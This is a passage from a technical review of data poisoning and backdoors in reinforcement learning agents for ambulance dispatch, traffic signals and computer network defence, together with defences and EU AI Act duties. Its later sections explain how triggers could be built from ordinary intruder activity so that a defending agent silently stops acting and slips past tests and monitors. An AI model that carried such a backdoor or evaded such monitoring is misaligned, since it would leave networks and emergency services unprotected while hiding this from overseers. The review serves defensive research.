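Callers in A each wait 8 minutes longer and callers in B each wait 8 minutes less, so total waiting time rises by 16 minutes a day. A test on the same records would not reveal this. Counting all 13 recorded calls as real gives a mean wait of about 10.3 minutes with the ambulance in A and 9.7 with it in B, so the move would look like an improvement.

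This is poisoning without a backdoor, and it would skew any method that learns from the records, including a compliance table. False records could distort both the training of an agent like the one in Nashville and the call rates it observes afterwards. The false calls would also raise $\lambda_g$ for their region, which would increase the region's weight in the higher-level agent's objective.

Almost a quarter of the records in the example are false, but the share could look much smaller in a real city. Nashville's 173 calls a day average about five per depot, so three extra calls a day could make one depot look much busier while adding less than 2% to the city's total. The attacker would have to add them for every day the training data cover, which means 1,095 false records for a full year.

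An employee or intruder who can edit the dispatch database could add that many, as could a contractor who cleans the data or converts addresses into map positions. The motive might be money, for example if a private operator is paid to keep an ambulance in B. A hoax caller needs no computer access, but each hoax sends out a real crew, who will report that they found no patient. A faulty address system that assigns calls from A to B can have the same effect by accident.

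Dispatchers would not hear the false calls if someone added them to the database later, but they might notice that the ambulance in B was often idle while crews kept arriving late in A. One day's figures wouldn't prove tampering, because a zone that averages four calls a day will have seven or more on about one day in nine (assuming that calls arrive independently). But over 30 days, B should have about 120 real calls, give or take 11, and the database would show about 210. Real calls also produce other records, including a recording, a crew's log and often a hospital admission, so a monthly comparison with any of these would expose the false ones.

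Falsified records could similarly mislead an emergency department's agent. If someone made a certain kind of 40-minute consultation look like a 10-minute one, the agent would put those patients first. In the earlier example, the urgent patient would then wait 50 minutes instead of 20. A nurse or doctor who can see the patient would be more likely to catch this than a dispatcher looking at a map.

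### Backdoors and false data in road traffic

The closest known experiments with backdoors concern RL agents that control traffic signals and cars. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor planted in a simulated signal controller. Normally the agent tries to reduce the waiting time of every vehicle at the junction. When the attacker's vehicle drives in an unusual way that acts as the trigger, the agent considers only that vehicle's waiting time. The paper reports that the attack is effective and has a negligible effect on normal operation, although its abstract gives no success rate. An attacker could use this trigger without tampering with the signal's software or sensors, since the sensors would correctly report what the car did.

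An earlier attack, *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020), put a backdoor in a self-driving car rather than a traffic signal. The car was meant to smooth out traffic jams by adjusting its speed among human drivers. The trigger was a particular combination of the positions and speeds of nearby cars, which a malicious driver could partly bring about. Wang and colleagues retrained a clean agent on a mixture of normal and triggered data. In simulation, one backdoor made the car start a jam, and another made it accelerate into the vehicle in front, which an attacker might want for an insurance claim. Without the trigger, the agent's return fell by at most 1%.

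Sivagnanam and colleagues' ambulance agents used DDPG, the same algorithm Wang and colleagues used, so the learning method offers no obvious protection against backdoors. A trigger would be harder to arrange, though. An attacker could tie up ambulances with hoax calls, but everyone else's calls also affect what the agent observes, so the attacker would control only part of it, as with Huang and colleagues' robot.

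The Nashville design would also limit what a backdoored agent could do. The matching program allows only one ambulance per depot, so the agent can't send all 26 ambulances to the same place. When they are all free, ten of the 36 depots are empty whatever the agent chooses. A malicious agent could still leave ten neighbouring depots empty, so that an area the size of about two of the seven regions had no waiting ambulance. A rule outside the agent that requires some cover in every region would prevent that, with little loss of normal performance.

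Run-time attacks on traffic signals are better documented. Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's traffic data. An RL agent at each junction observed how many vehicles were arriving and leaving. The attack added an average of one to five false vehicles to the count, depending on its strength. Without the attack, the agents left fewer vehicles waiting than signals with fixed timings did. As the attack grew stronger, the agents did worse, and outside the rush hour they lost their advantage. The attack had no effect on the fixed signals because they use no live counts.

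The false counts were random in size and location but always too high, which may be why they did more harm than the random errors in the Nashville test. The agents had also trained for only ten runs of 200 steps each, very little for deep RL, so better-trained agents might cope better. The abstract presents "federation" as a remedy, but the experiments only compare two ways of sharing rewards between junctions, which is little evidence of a defence.

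*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) looks at drivers who send false reports to shorten their own journeys. They saved more time by coordinating their reports than by cheating alone, but the benefit shrank as the group grew. An ambulance service faces a milder version of this problem if callers learn that exaggerating symptoms brings help sooner.

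These attacks may soon matter outside simulation. According to CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, Stern thinks RL will eventually control real traffic signals. A poisoned signal controller could then delay ambulances even if the ambulance service didn't use RL.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, many of which appear in a list called Annex III. As EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains, the list includes AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets priorities among calls. It also includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". (EENA is the European Emergency Number Association.)

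A dispatch agent clearly belongs in this category. An agent that only chooses where idle ambulances wait is a less certain case because it doesn't dispatch anyone, though its choices affect who gets help first. An emergency department agent that ranks patients would probably count as triage, but one that only assigns rooms might not. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a section on this category that may settle these cases once the guidelines are final.

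*High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists exceptions for systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment that a person makes. A supplier might claim an exception for software that only suggests where ambulances should wait. The claim would be harder to defend if dispatchers accepted nearly every suggestion, as doctors did in the iNCDSS insulin trial.

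Annex III also covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. An agent that protects a grid from overloads might be high-risk. One that only sets prices or trades a battery's energy probably would not be, though energy-market rules may still apply to it. Article 6(1), which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces, separately classifies AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval under listed EU laws. An insulin-dosing agent would probably qualify, and its manufacturer would also have to meet medical-device rules.

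Article 15 of the Act contains the duties most relevant to poisoning. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components). The article also covers inputs designed to make a model fail, which are equivalent to run-time attacks. For systems that keep learning in use, suppliers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions.

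False calls in a dispatch database are a clear case of data poisoning. The malicious simulator in the Daze attack is harder to classify, because a simulator is neither a stored dataset nor a pre-trained component. The general duty to resist tampering would probably still cover it. But Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test for backdoors, so what it requires in practice will depend largely on technical standards and how strictly authorities interpret "where appropriate".

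The EU has given suppliers longer to prepare by moving the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The exact date is 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), and the duties for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. A service that starts a deep RL trial before the December 2027 date could meet Article 15 voluntarily by keeping a protected copy of its original call records and checking the training data against it.

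## Agents that defend computer networks

Few people call an ambulance in order to mislead the dispatch software, but an agent that defends a computer network always has an opponent. The opponent's moves are part of what the agent observes, so an attacker may be able to influence the agent without breaking into the machine that trains it. Researchers have tested both poisoning and backdoors on agents that do this job, though only in simulated and emulated networks. (A simulated network only calculates what would happen, while an emulated one runs real network software on virtual equipment.)

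### What the agent observes and does

Most large organisations run programs that raise an alert when they detect signs of an intrusion. Security staff decide which alerts are genuine and respond, perhaps by disconnecting a machine or by wiping it and restoring a clean copy. Foley and Highnam (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that relying on people makes the response slow and expensive. They cite an estimate that attackers in 2020 spent a median of 24 days inside a network before anyone detected them. An agent that acts on alerts could shorten only the part of that time after the first alert, and a careful intruder may not trigger one for weeks.

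An RL agent would make these decisions itself. It observes a list of values for each machine, such as whether someone has scanned it for weaknesses and whether an attacker seems to control it. It can then investigate the machine, stop a suspicious program, isolate the machine from the network, restore it, or set up a decoy (a fake service meant only to attract attackers). Researchers call the defender the blue agent, the attacker the red agent and ordinary users green agents. In training, the red and green agents are usually programs too, and the blue agent learns to treat their behaviour as part of its environment.

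The reward has to balance security against service, because restoring a machine interrupts somebody's work. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the agent receives −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for not intervening.

Suppose the −2 penalty applies at every step, and the agent receives a doubtful alert about one machine. If the alert is true, a clearer one will follow three steps later. If we ignore the small bonus for inaction, restoring the machine now loses 1 point whether the alert is true or false. Waiting loses nothing if the alert is false, but 7 points if it is true (2 for each of the three steps and 1 for the restoration). The agent should therefore restore the machine if the chance of a real intrusion is above 1/7, or about 14%. If the designer raises the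 penalty for restoring to 4, waiting on a true alert loses 10 points and the threshold becomes 40%. Anyone who can edit this number can therefore make the agent much slower to act, without planting a trigger.

### The CAGE contests

The best-known tests of such agents are the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, public contests in which teams train agents to defend a simulated network. The agent described by Foley and Highnam won the first challenge, which dates from 2021.

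The network in that challenge had 13 hosts (nine user computers and four servers) divided among three subnets, or sections of the network. The attacker began with control of one user computer, which the defender could not restore. Taking turns with the defender, the attacker tried to reach the "operational server" from there and disrupt its services. The defender observed four bits for each host, 52 in all, which recorded whether the attacker had scanned or exploited the host and how much control it had there.

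Every turn, the defender lost 0.1 points for each ordinary host and 1 point for each server on which the attacker had administrator access, and 10 points if the attacker was disrupting the operational server. It also lost 1 point each time it restored a host. The best possible score was therefore zero.

The contest used two active attackers. One knew the network's layout and headed almost straight for the operational server, while the other had to explore one subnet after another. Foley and Highnam trained a separate PPO agent against each attacker and gave the agents a bonus for trying actions whose results were hard to predict. They then trained a controller to choose which agent should act at each step. The table shows average scores from their extended tests.

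| Defender | Against the direct attacker | Against the exploring attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained against the direct attacker | −10.80 | −61.05 | −35.93 |
| Agent trained against the exploring attacker | −38.52 | −7.06 | −22.79 |
| Controller choosing between the two agents | −11.01 | −5.84 | −8.43 |
| Same two agents, told which attacker they face | −10.70 | −6.12 | −8.41 |
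| Same two agents, chosen at random | −41.68 | −33.52 | −37.60 |

The controller did almost as well as a version that was given the attacker's identity in advance. But each specialised agent did about five or six times worse against the attacker it had not been trained against, even though the network was the same and both attackers targeted the same server. Real intruders differ from one another far more than these two programs did.

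In the contest's own evaluation, runs of 100 turns gave average scores of −8.09 against the direct attacker and −4.58 against the explorer. Foley and Highnam conclude that "on average" the attacker never compromised the operational server, since a single turn of disruption loses the agent 10 points. The averages can't establish that, because one such turn in every ten runs would lower the average by only 1 point. The agent also scored a perfect zero when there was no attack, so it never restored a machine needlessly, but the scoring didn't penalise most of its other actions.

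### From a simulated network to a real one

Later versions of the contest have become standard benchmarks, but critics have found them too easy in some ways. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) examined the simulator from the second challenge, in which the defender by default saw everything the attacker did. Real detection tools miss a great deal, so the researchers gave each kind of attacker behaviour a more realistic chance of detection, such as 50% for adding a user account, 15% for starting a process and 5% for opening a new session. The agent's performance depended heavily on these figures, so an agent trained with perfect information might fail on a real network.

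They also argue that such an agent wastes effort learning to interpret raw records that existing security tools already interpret. When they replaced the records with alerts from simulated detection tools, the agent did at least as well as before. However, the detector in that comparison was perfect, so the test doesn't show how well the agent copes with incomplete alerts.

Hicks and colleagues base their paper on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. They consider the difference between the training environment and a real network a harder problem than the learning algorithms, and they divide this difference into two parts.

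They call the first part the virtualisation gap, meaning that the simulated machines, users and attackers behave differently from real ones. If the simulator has no realistic users, the agent may learn to stop attackers by cutting connections that people need. If the simulated attackers always follow the same plan, the agent learns to beat that plan and little else, much like the specialised agents in the table.

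The second part, the modelling gap, comes from how designers represent a network as observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Workshop participants complained about "magic" observations that a simulator can supply but no real tool could, such as an entry stating with certainty that an attacker controls a machine. Turn-taking is also unrealistic, because restoring a real server may take many minutes, during which the attacker carries on. Contests also reset the network after a fixed number of turns, so an agent trained only on these short runs isn't rewarded for preparing for real intruders, some of whom wait for months before they act.

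An agent can score well and still have these problems, because the score measures only how well it maximised the reward as written. Hicks and colleagues recommend also checking, over several independent training runs, which machines the attacker reached, how often, and how the agent responded.

Networks also change all the time, but a neural network usually has a fixed number of inputs, so adding a fourteenth machine to the CAGE network would normally mean retraining the agent. Oesch and colleagues note that retraining can take millions of simulated runs, which an organisation could not carry out on its own network. Newer designs that process each machine separately cope better with changes in network size. Until these designs are reliable, an organisation would have to retrain its agent in the simulator regularly, and an attacker would have another chance to tamper with the simulator each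 time.

### How close these agents are to use

In 2024, Oesch and colleagues wrote that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice". The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has since moved beyond simulation. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence research programme built four training environments, from a simple abstract simulator called Yawning Titan to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in a mid-level simulator, PrimAITE, and transfer it to PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 NATO symposium paper by Short that reported "some success" with this, after much engineering work.

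PalisAIDE's machines run real software, but nobody depends on the system for their daily work. The transfer therefore goes beyond the first deployment stage, simulation, but falls short of a supervised trial on a working network. The second stage, replay on real records, has limited value here because the attacker in an old record can't respond to the agent.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) planned a more demanding test in its CASTLE programme. According to Oesch and colleagues, the programme paid separate contractors to build the simulated network, the emulated network and the agents. The agents' developers had to show that their agents worked on part of an existing network. If people were using that part at the time, the test would count as a supervised trial.

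The 2024 conclusion is still consistent with what Hicks and colleagues reported two years later, that moving an agent from training to a real network remains the central difficulty. However, some organisations could be using RL without disclosing it, since they have good reasons not to publish how they defend themselves.

Developers can also build a defending agent from a language model, which already has broad knowledge of computers and security from its training on text. Hicks and colleagues see an advantage for RL because an RL agent learns to reach a goal purely from interaction, and attackers often succeed by exploiting what people assumed when they designed a system. But they suggest using language models inside the training environment, to simulate attackers and users that behave in more varied ways than a fixed program. That would make the training more realistic, but it would also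 add another outside component that the developer has to trust, because whoever controls the simulated attacker controls much of what the defender experiences.

### False readings during training

The earliest detailed poisoning experiments on such agents, in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018), used a network in which a central program controls how all the switches forward traffic. This suits an RL agent because it can observe and rearrange the whole network from one place.

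Han and colleagues used an emulated network with 32 machines and 48 links. Three machines were already compromised, and the attacker was trying to reach a critical server. At each step, the agent could isolate and repair a machine, reconnect one, move the critical server elsewhere, or do nothing. They assumed that a detection system found 90% of compromised machines and raised no false alarms. They trained two agents with different algorithms, DDQN (a refinement of DQN) and A3C. Each learned to isolate four machines in a particular order, which protected the server and kept 21 machines (DDQN) or 20 machines (A3C) uncompromised and able to reach it.

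The agents were meant to keep learning while they defended the network, so an attacker inside it could poison their training. Han and colleagues first reversed the sign of 5% of the rewards, choosing those that would disrupt learning most. The DDQN agent took longer to learn, sometimes much longer, but still found the best response.

The second attack falsified what the agents observed. At each step, the attacker could make one compromised machine look clean and one clean machine look compromised. The attacker chose the pair that most discouraged the agent from taking the action it had so far learned was best. The average number of machines saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. The attacker altered only one reward in twenty but could alter the observation at every step, so these results don't prove that false observations are inherently worse than false rewards.

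That version of the attack requires a copy of the agent and the ability to falsify the reading for any machine. Han and colleagues therefore tested attackers with more limited capabilities. When the attacker could make only two particular machines look compromised and two others look clean, the agents still saved fewer than half as many machines as they did without an attack. An attacker who had no copy of the agent and trained a substitute instead did almost as well. Poisoning only the first three steps of each training run also worked, though less well.

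As a countermeasure, they increased positive rewards by 5% when the agent had chosen the action deliberately instead of exploring at random. The idea is that a positive reward marks a fairly good action, which is the kind the attacker is trying to discourage. In their test, the agent became much less vulnerable, but they described the results as preliminary.

The countermeasure did not work well in their next study, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019). The new network had 100 machines and 172 links, and the attacker knew about only 34 or 51 of the machines, depending on the test. The attacker trained its own agent on the part it could observe and used that agent to choose the false readings. Without poisoning, the defender could save 92 machines in the first test and 82 in the second.

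In the strongest attack, the attacker knew about 51 machines, could falsify the readings of ten of them, and changed up to four readings at each step. The attacker compromised the critical server in almost 100% of the runs. The attacker never had access to the defender's model, so keeping it secret would have made little difference.

Han and colleagues then tried an "inversion" defence, which reverses the attacker's method. The attacker looks for false readings that make a good action seem worse. For each training record, the defender looks for changes to the readings that would make the agent's preferred action seem better, and trains the agent on the corrected record. The share of runs in which the critical server was compromised dropped to less than 30% on average. The defender didn't need to know which machines the attacker could falsify, or exactly how many readings it changed.

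When Han and colleagues used this method with no attack under way, the agents usually still learned the best response, even though searching for more favourable readings could erase genuine alarms. The DDQN agents that didn't learn it lost only one extra machine. A bigger drawback is that the defender has to test changes to every machine in the network for every record, which slowed training considerably. The attacker in these tests also made no attempt to get around the defence. A failure rate approaching 30% would still be unacceptable for a server that an organisation can't do without.

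Like the CityLearn battery agents, these agents coped far better with random errors than with deliberate ones. Han and colleagues report that the agents performed about equally well at any detection rate of 75% or higher, but that a few chosen false readings at each step could make them lose the critical server.

### A backdoor that makes the agent do nothing

The false readings in these studies harmed the agents without needing a trigger. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* tested backdoors meant to make an agent for the second CAGE challenge do nothing. The inception attack rewrites the agent's stored experience so that this target action appears to have produced good results that actually came from other actions.

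At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack's success rate was 93.2%, compared with 0.1% for SleeperNets and 5.6% for TrojDRL under the same limits on rewards. When the researchers removed only the rewritten actions, the success rate stayed below 5%.

This was one of the hardest tasks the researchers tried to attack. The agent trained for 5 million steps, and the attacker had to add the trigger to about 50,000 of them, or 1%. At half that rate, the attack succeeded 30.6% of the time on average. Results varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points at both rates. The researchers suspect the task was hard to attack because the agent had many actions to choose from and doing nothing was never the best one.

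Without the trigger, agents with the inception backdoor had an average return of −45.5, slightly better than the −50.2 and −53.1 of agents poisoned by the two older attacks. The standard deviations were eight or nine points, so these differences mean little.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* shows in simulation that an agent defending a network can learn to stand aside when it sees a trigger, but it does not show that an intruder could produce that trigger on a real network. The trigger was a single true-or-false value that the researchers added to the end of the observation. They chose it so that no normal observation could contain the trigger, which allowed a clean comparison between attacks. A real stream of alerts has no such field, and an attacker who could add one could probably interfere with the network more directly.

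Other work on backdoors has not yet filled this gap. In the thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) reviews network defence at length but tests the attacks only on Atari games and MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and leaves their use against network-defence agents to later research.

A backdoored agent could do a lot of harm if it stopped defending the network. If this happened in the first CAGE challenge and the attacker reached the operational server by turn 20, the defender would lose at least 800 points from disruption over the remaining 80 turns, compared with an average loss of about 8 when the agent was working properly.

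Inaction is also hard to recognise as a fault, because a good defender does nothing most of the time. Many reward functions encourage this to avoid disturbing users. Someone reading the agent's log after an incident would find a period with no actions, which could just as easily mean that the detection tools had missed the intruder.

An attacker might instead choose a target action that causes immediate, visible damage. The agent in the 32-machine network could isolate any machine, including the critical server, so a backdoor could make it take that server offline without the attacker ever reaching it. Staff would notice within minutes and could reconnect the server, but the agent would isolate it again if the trigger were still present.

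### Triggers made of network activity

To set off a backdoor in an insulin agent, an attacker would have to influence a patient's meals or sensor readings, but an intruder in a network changes the defending agent's observations just by operating there. When the intruder scans a machine or takes it over, detection tools accurately report this to the agent. A trigger could therefore be an unusual combination of ordinary hostile actions, much as the backdoored traffic signal responded to the way one car drove. Checking the agent's inputs for tampering would not reveal the trigger, because the inputs would be accurate.

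Suppose the trigger in the first CAGE network is that three particular user computers are compromised, in addition to the one the attacker starts with. Once the attacker compromises those three, the agent stops defending. The trigger would then stay active, because the three computers remain compromised until somebody restores them.

With eight user computers to choose from, there are only

$$\binom{8}{3} = 56$$

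possible sets of three, so a thorough test might find this backdoor. If testers ran 1,000 simulated attacks that each took three of the eight at random, about 18 would hit the chosen set. If each of those runs scored −800 and the others −8, the average would fall to about −22, which the testers could hardly miss.

However, the attackers in most simulators don't choose at random. The direct attacker in the first CAGE challenge follows nearly the same path every time, so a test against it might never produce the chosen set. The varied attackers that Hicks and colleagues recommend for realism would therefore also help reveal backdoors.

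In a larger network, the attacker has many more combinations to choose from, and more still if the agent remembers earlier observations and can respond to the order of events. Hicks and colleagues warn that irrelevant details in the observation may give attackers more options for a trigger. For example, the exact order in which somebody scanned 12 machines is of little use to an agent but could serve as a trigger. Leaving out such details would make the agent easier to train and harder to attack.

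The attacker also has to make sure that the agent observes the trigger. If the trigger consists of four events, each with an independent 50% chance of causing an alert, all four alerts appear together only one time in 16. If the chance is 15% each, this happens about once in 2,000 attempts, and the attacker would probably get caught first. An attacker would do better to use noisy behaviour that detection tools nearly always report, even though intruders normally try to hide from these tools.

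The problem with noisy behaviour is that other people produce it too. Strangers constantly scan machines that face the internet, and legitimate users set off false alarms. A simple trigger might therefore appear by accident and expose the backdoor, while a complicated one might fail because unrelated alerts changed the rest of the observation. Huang and colleagues found with their robot that an attacker can deal with such variation by training the backdoor on many versions of the trigger. This would be easiest for someone who controls the simulator, since its red agent could perform the trigger in every kind of situation. A simulator backdoor such as Daze might also suit this task, because it relies on random actions having bad results, and a defender that acts at random would leave intruders alone and restore healthy machines.

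### Human approval, limited permissions and speed

One safeguard is to have a person approve each action the agent recommends. This would stop a backdoor that makes the agent try to isolate a critical server, provided that the person questions the recommendation. They may not, since doctors in the iNCDSS insulin trial accepted nearly every recommendation. Approval does not stop a backdoor that keeps the agent idle, because an idle agent recommends nothing for the person to reject.

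Requiring human approval also gives up much of the speed that makes the agent attractive. In the 32-machine network, the best response was to isolate four machines one after another. Suppose the attacker takes over another machine every five minutes and a person needs ten minutes to approve each isolation. The fourth isolation comes after 40 minutes, when the attacker has taken eight more machines. Approving all four steps at once reduces the delay to ten minutes and the attacker's gain to two machines, but the plan may no longer fit the situation by the time the agent completes it. The need for speed may also be growing. Hicks and colleagues count the misuse of AI among the growing threats to networks and cite a 2025 report by Anthropic on an espionage campaign that AI orchestrated.

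Limiting the agent's permissions has smaller drawbacks. An organisation could let the agent isolate or restore user computers immediately but require approval for servers. In the first CAGE network, the agent could then act alone on nine of the 13 machines, and even a backdoored agent couldn't shut down the services everyone depends on. However, the defence would be slower on servers, where an intrusion does the most harm, so this works best if the agent usually stops attackers before they reach one.

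The software that carries out the agent's actions can enforce such rules. Hicks and colleagues recommend blocking actions that make no sense in the current situation, mainly because this speeds up training. The same mechanism could permanently prevent the agent from isolating a critical server. It would have to run outside the trained neural network, where poisoned training can't change it.

Oesch and colleagues suggest replacing one general agent with several narrow ones, each for a single stage of defence, such as responding to an intrusion or recovering from it. They suggest this mainly because agents with fewer actions are easier to train, test and replace. It would also limit the damage from a backdoor, because an agent that can only restore machines can't disconnect them. But if all the agents were trained in the same poisoned simulator, one trigger could disable them all at once.

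Limiting how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour would work somewhat like the insulin allowance in GlucOS. With a limit of five, a malicious agent could not shut down a whole office before someone intervened. But if a real attack spread to 30 machines at once, the agent would need six hours to isolate them all. Staff would need a quick way to raise the limit and some evidence, independent of the agent, that the attack was real.

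Permissions restrict what the agent can do but can't make an idle agent act, so the organisation also needs a separate rule for unanswered alerts. If the agent takes its information from existing detection tools, as Oesch and colleagues propose, those tools can also send serious alerts straight to a person. Under the rule, they might call someone whenever a server has had a serious alert for five minutes and the agent has done nothing about it. This doesn't slow the response while the agent is working properly, because the agent acts first and the rule only covers what it leaves undone. Staff would still have to deal with false alarms that the agent had been right to ignore, and an intruder who avoids causing serious alerts would get past both the agent and the rule.

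## Finding and removing backdoors

Approval rules, permissions and dose limits restrict what a backdoored agent can do, but they leave the backdoor in place. Researchers have also developed methods to find a backdoor or stop it from working. They have tested these methods on games, simulated robots and simulated wireless networks, so it is unclear how well they would work on an agent that sets prices, doses insulin, sends ambulances or defends a computer network.

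### Filtering what the agent observes

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, put a filter between the environment and the agent. The user first records $n$ observations in an environment that contains no triggers. In simplified form, with each reading measured from its average, the filter calculates the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i s_i^{\top}$$

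which describes how the readings vary together. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the separate directions of this variation. The filter keeps the directions in which clean observations vary most, stores them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and passes on

$$\hat{s} = U U^{\top} s$$

so that anything outside those directions disappears.

For example, two thermometers in the same room always agree, so clean readings vary along only one direction, with both rising or falling together. If an attacker's trigger raises the second thermometer from 20 to 30 degrees and leaves the first at 20, the filter changes both readings to 25. This removes the disagreement that formed the trigger, but the agent now observes a room 5 degrees warmer than it is.

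Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered agent's return stays within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, even when triggers appear. The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely in directions the filter removes. It also requires a number of clean observations of the order of

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an observation. This grows very quickly with $\gamma$. For a thermostat with three readings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it is 300 million observations, or more than 8,000 years of fifteen-minute steps. (The formula leaves out a constant factor, and a worst-case bound like this usually asks for far more data than a method needs in practice.)

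The assumption about the trigger is a bigger problem. Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on the game Breakout with a white square in a corner of the screen, which looks nothing like the rest of the game. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) replaced the square with a missing tile in the wall that the player has to break. Missing tiles are normal in Breakout, but the rules make this gap practically impossible. The filter let the new trigger through, and the agent's score didn't recover. Changing the number of directions the filter kept, up to 28,000, made little difference.

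For example, if the trigger sets both thermometers to 37 degrees, the readings still agree, so the filter passes them on unchanged. A range check would catch 37 degrees, but not an unusual combination of ordinary values.

The filter might do better against the CS-GBA trigger, which raises one reading and leaves related ones alone, if those readings normally move together closely. It looks less suitable for network defence. A filter built from weeks without intrusions would have no directions that represent them, so it could erase real alarms. If the user added simulated attacks on every machine to the clean data, the filter would keep nearly every direction and so also let the attacker's trigger through.

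Filtering can also harm normal performance. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a backdoored Breakout agent. Filtering raised the agent's score with the trigger present from 33 to 221, but cut its score without the trigger from 445 to 212. The filter may have had too little data. Yu, Yin and colleagues used ten runs of at most 2,000 steps each in their timing test, while Vyas and colleagues used 32,768 observations in one of their tests.

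### Searching for the trigger and retraining

In *SHINE* (2024), Yuan, Guo and colleagues look for the trigger by working out which parts of the agent's observations led to its actions. They then retrain the agent so that the trigger no longer affects it. They prove that this improves the agent's performance when the trigger is present and limits how much its performance can change when it is absent. An earlier method, BIRD (2023), also reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent.

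Both methods work well against TrojDRL but fail against InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a finished network. Vyas and colleagues tested them on three games, with these average scores when the trigger was present:

| Game | SHINE, TrojDRL | SHINE, InfrectroRL | BIRD, TrojDRL | BIRD, InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 16.9 |
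| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 263.5 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the InfrectroRL agents still lost almost every point after treatment. One likely reason is that InfrectroRL's hidden switch gives no output until the observation almost matches the trigger. A search that changes the observation gradually would therefore produce no signal as it approached the trigger.

SHINE and BIRD also did less well when Yu and colleagues tested them against an attack that keeps false rewards within the normal range, the approach behind Q-Incept. SHINE recovered 72% of the performance lost to the backdoor and BIRD 64%, compared with 107% and 88% against older attacks. (A figure above 100% means the treated agent did better than a clean one.) This weakness matters outside games because Q-Incept taught a simulated network defender to do nothing.

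Ordinary extra training, with no search for a trigger, gives uneven results. In the same study, it raised a backdoored Breakout agent's score from 33 to 309 when the trigger was present. In Pong, the score with the trigger barely changed, and the score without it fell from 16.9 to 7.1.

*Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo tree search in a simulator to find sequences of opponent moves that make the agent's return collapse. When it recognises such a sequence during operation, it plans a few steps ahead in the simulator and replaces the agent's action with a safer one. The method needs no retraining and no access to the agent's weights. The paper reports that it found the trigger more than 99% of the time in a contest between two simulated humanoids, and that the protected agent's win rate rose from 35% to 53%. In simulated O-RAN wireless networks (mobile networks built from interchangeable parts),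 it raised the detection rate for well-hidden triggers by more than 61 percentage points.

This approach would suit agents that defend computer networks, where the trigger may be a series of moves by an intruder. Testers could search for the trigger by having a simulated attacker try many combinations of machines. However, a backdoored agent that lets the intruder proceed would lose a lot of reward only if the attack succeeded, so the search would have to continue long after the trigger appeared.

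Methods that look for lost reward need a simulator the user can trust. A Daze simulator never carries out the target action when the trigger is present, so a user who checks its runs for unusually low scores will find no sign of the backdoor.

### Watching for unusual actions

BehaviorGuard, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, ignores triggers and rewards and monitors how likely the agent is to choose each action. For each action $k$, it calculates

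$$z_k = \frac{p_k - m_k}{d_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the agent gives to that action at the current step, and $m_k$ and $d_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean operation. The step's drift score is half the sum of the squares of these values over all the actions. If a thermostat normally turns the heating on with probability 0.3, give or take 0.1, a probability of 0.4 gives a score of 1 and a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 36.

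A step counts as abnormal if its score is higher than 95% of clean scores. After five abnormal steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with the most common action at the same point in clean runs. Yu and colleagues report that BehaviorGuard recovered between 95% and 109% of lost performance across four groups of attacks, including the attack with limited rewards.

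These results come from the method's developers, and none of the attackers tried to avoid detection. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who do to future work, along with recalibrating the method when conditions change.

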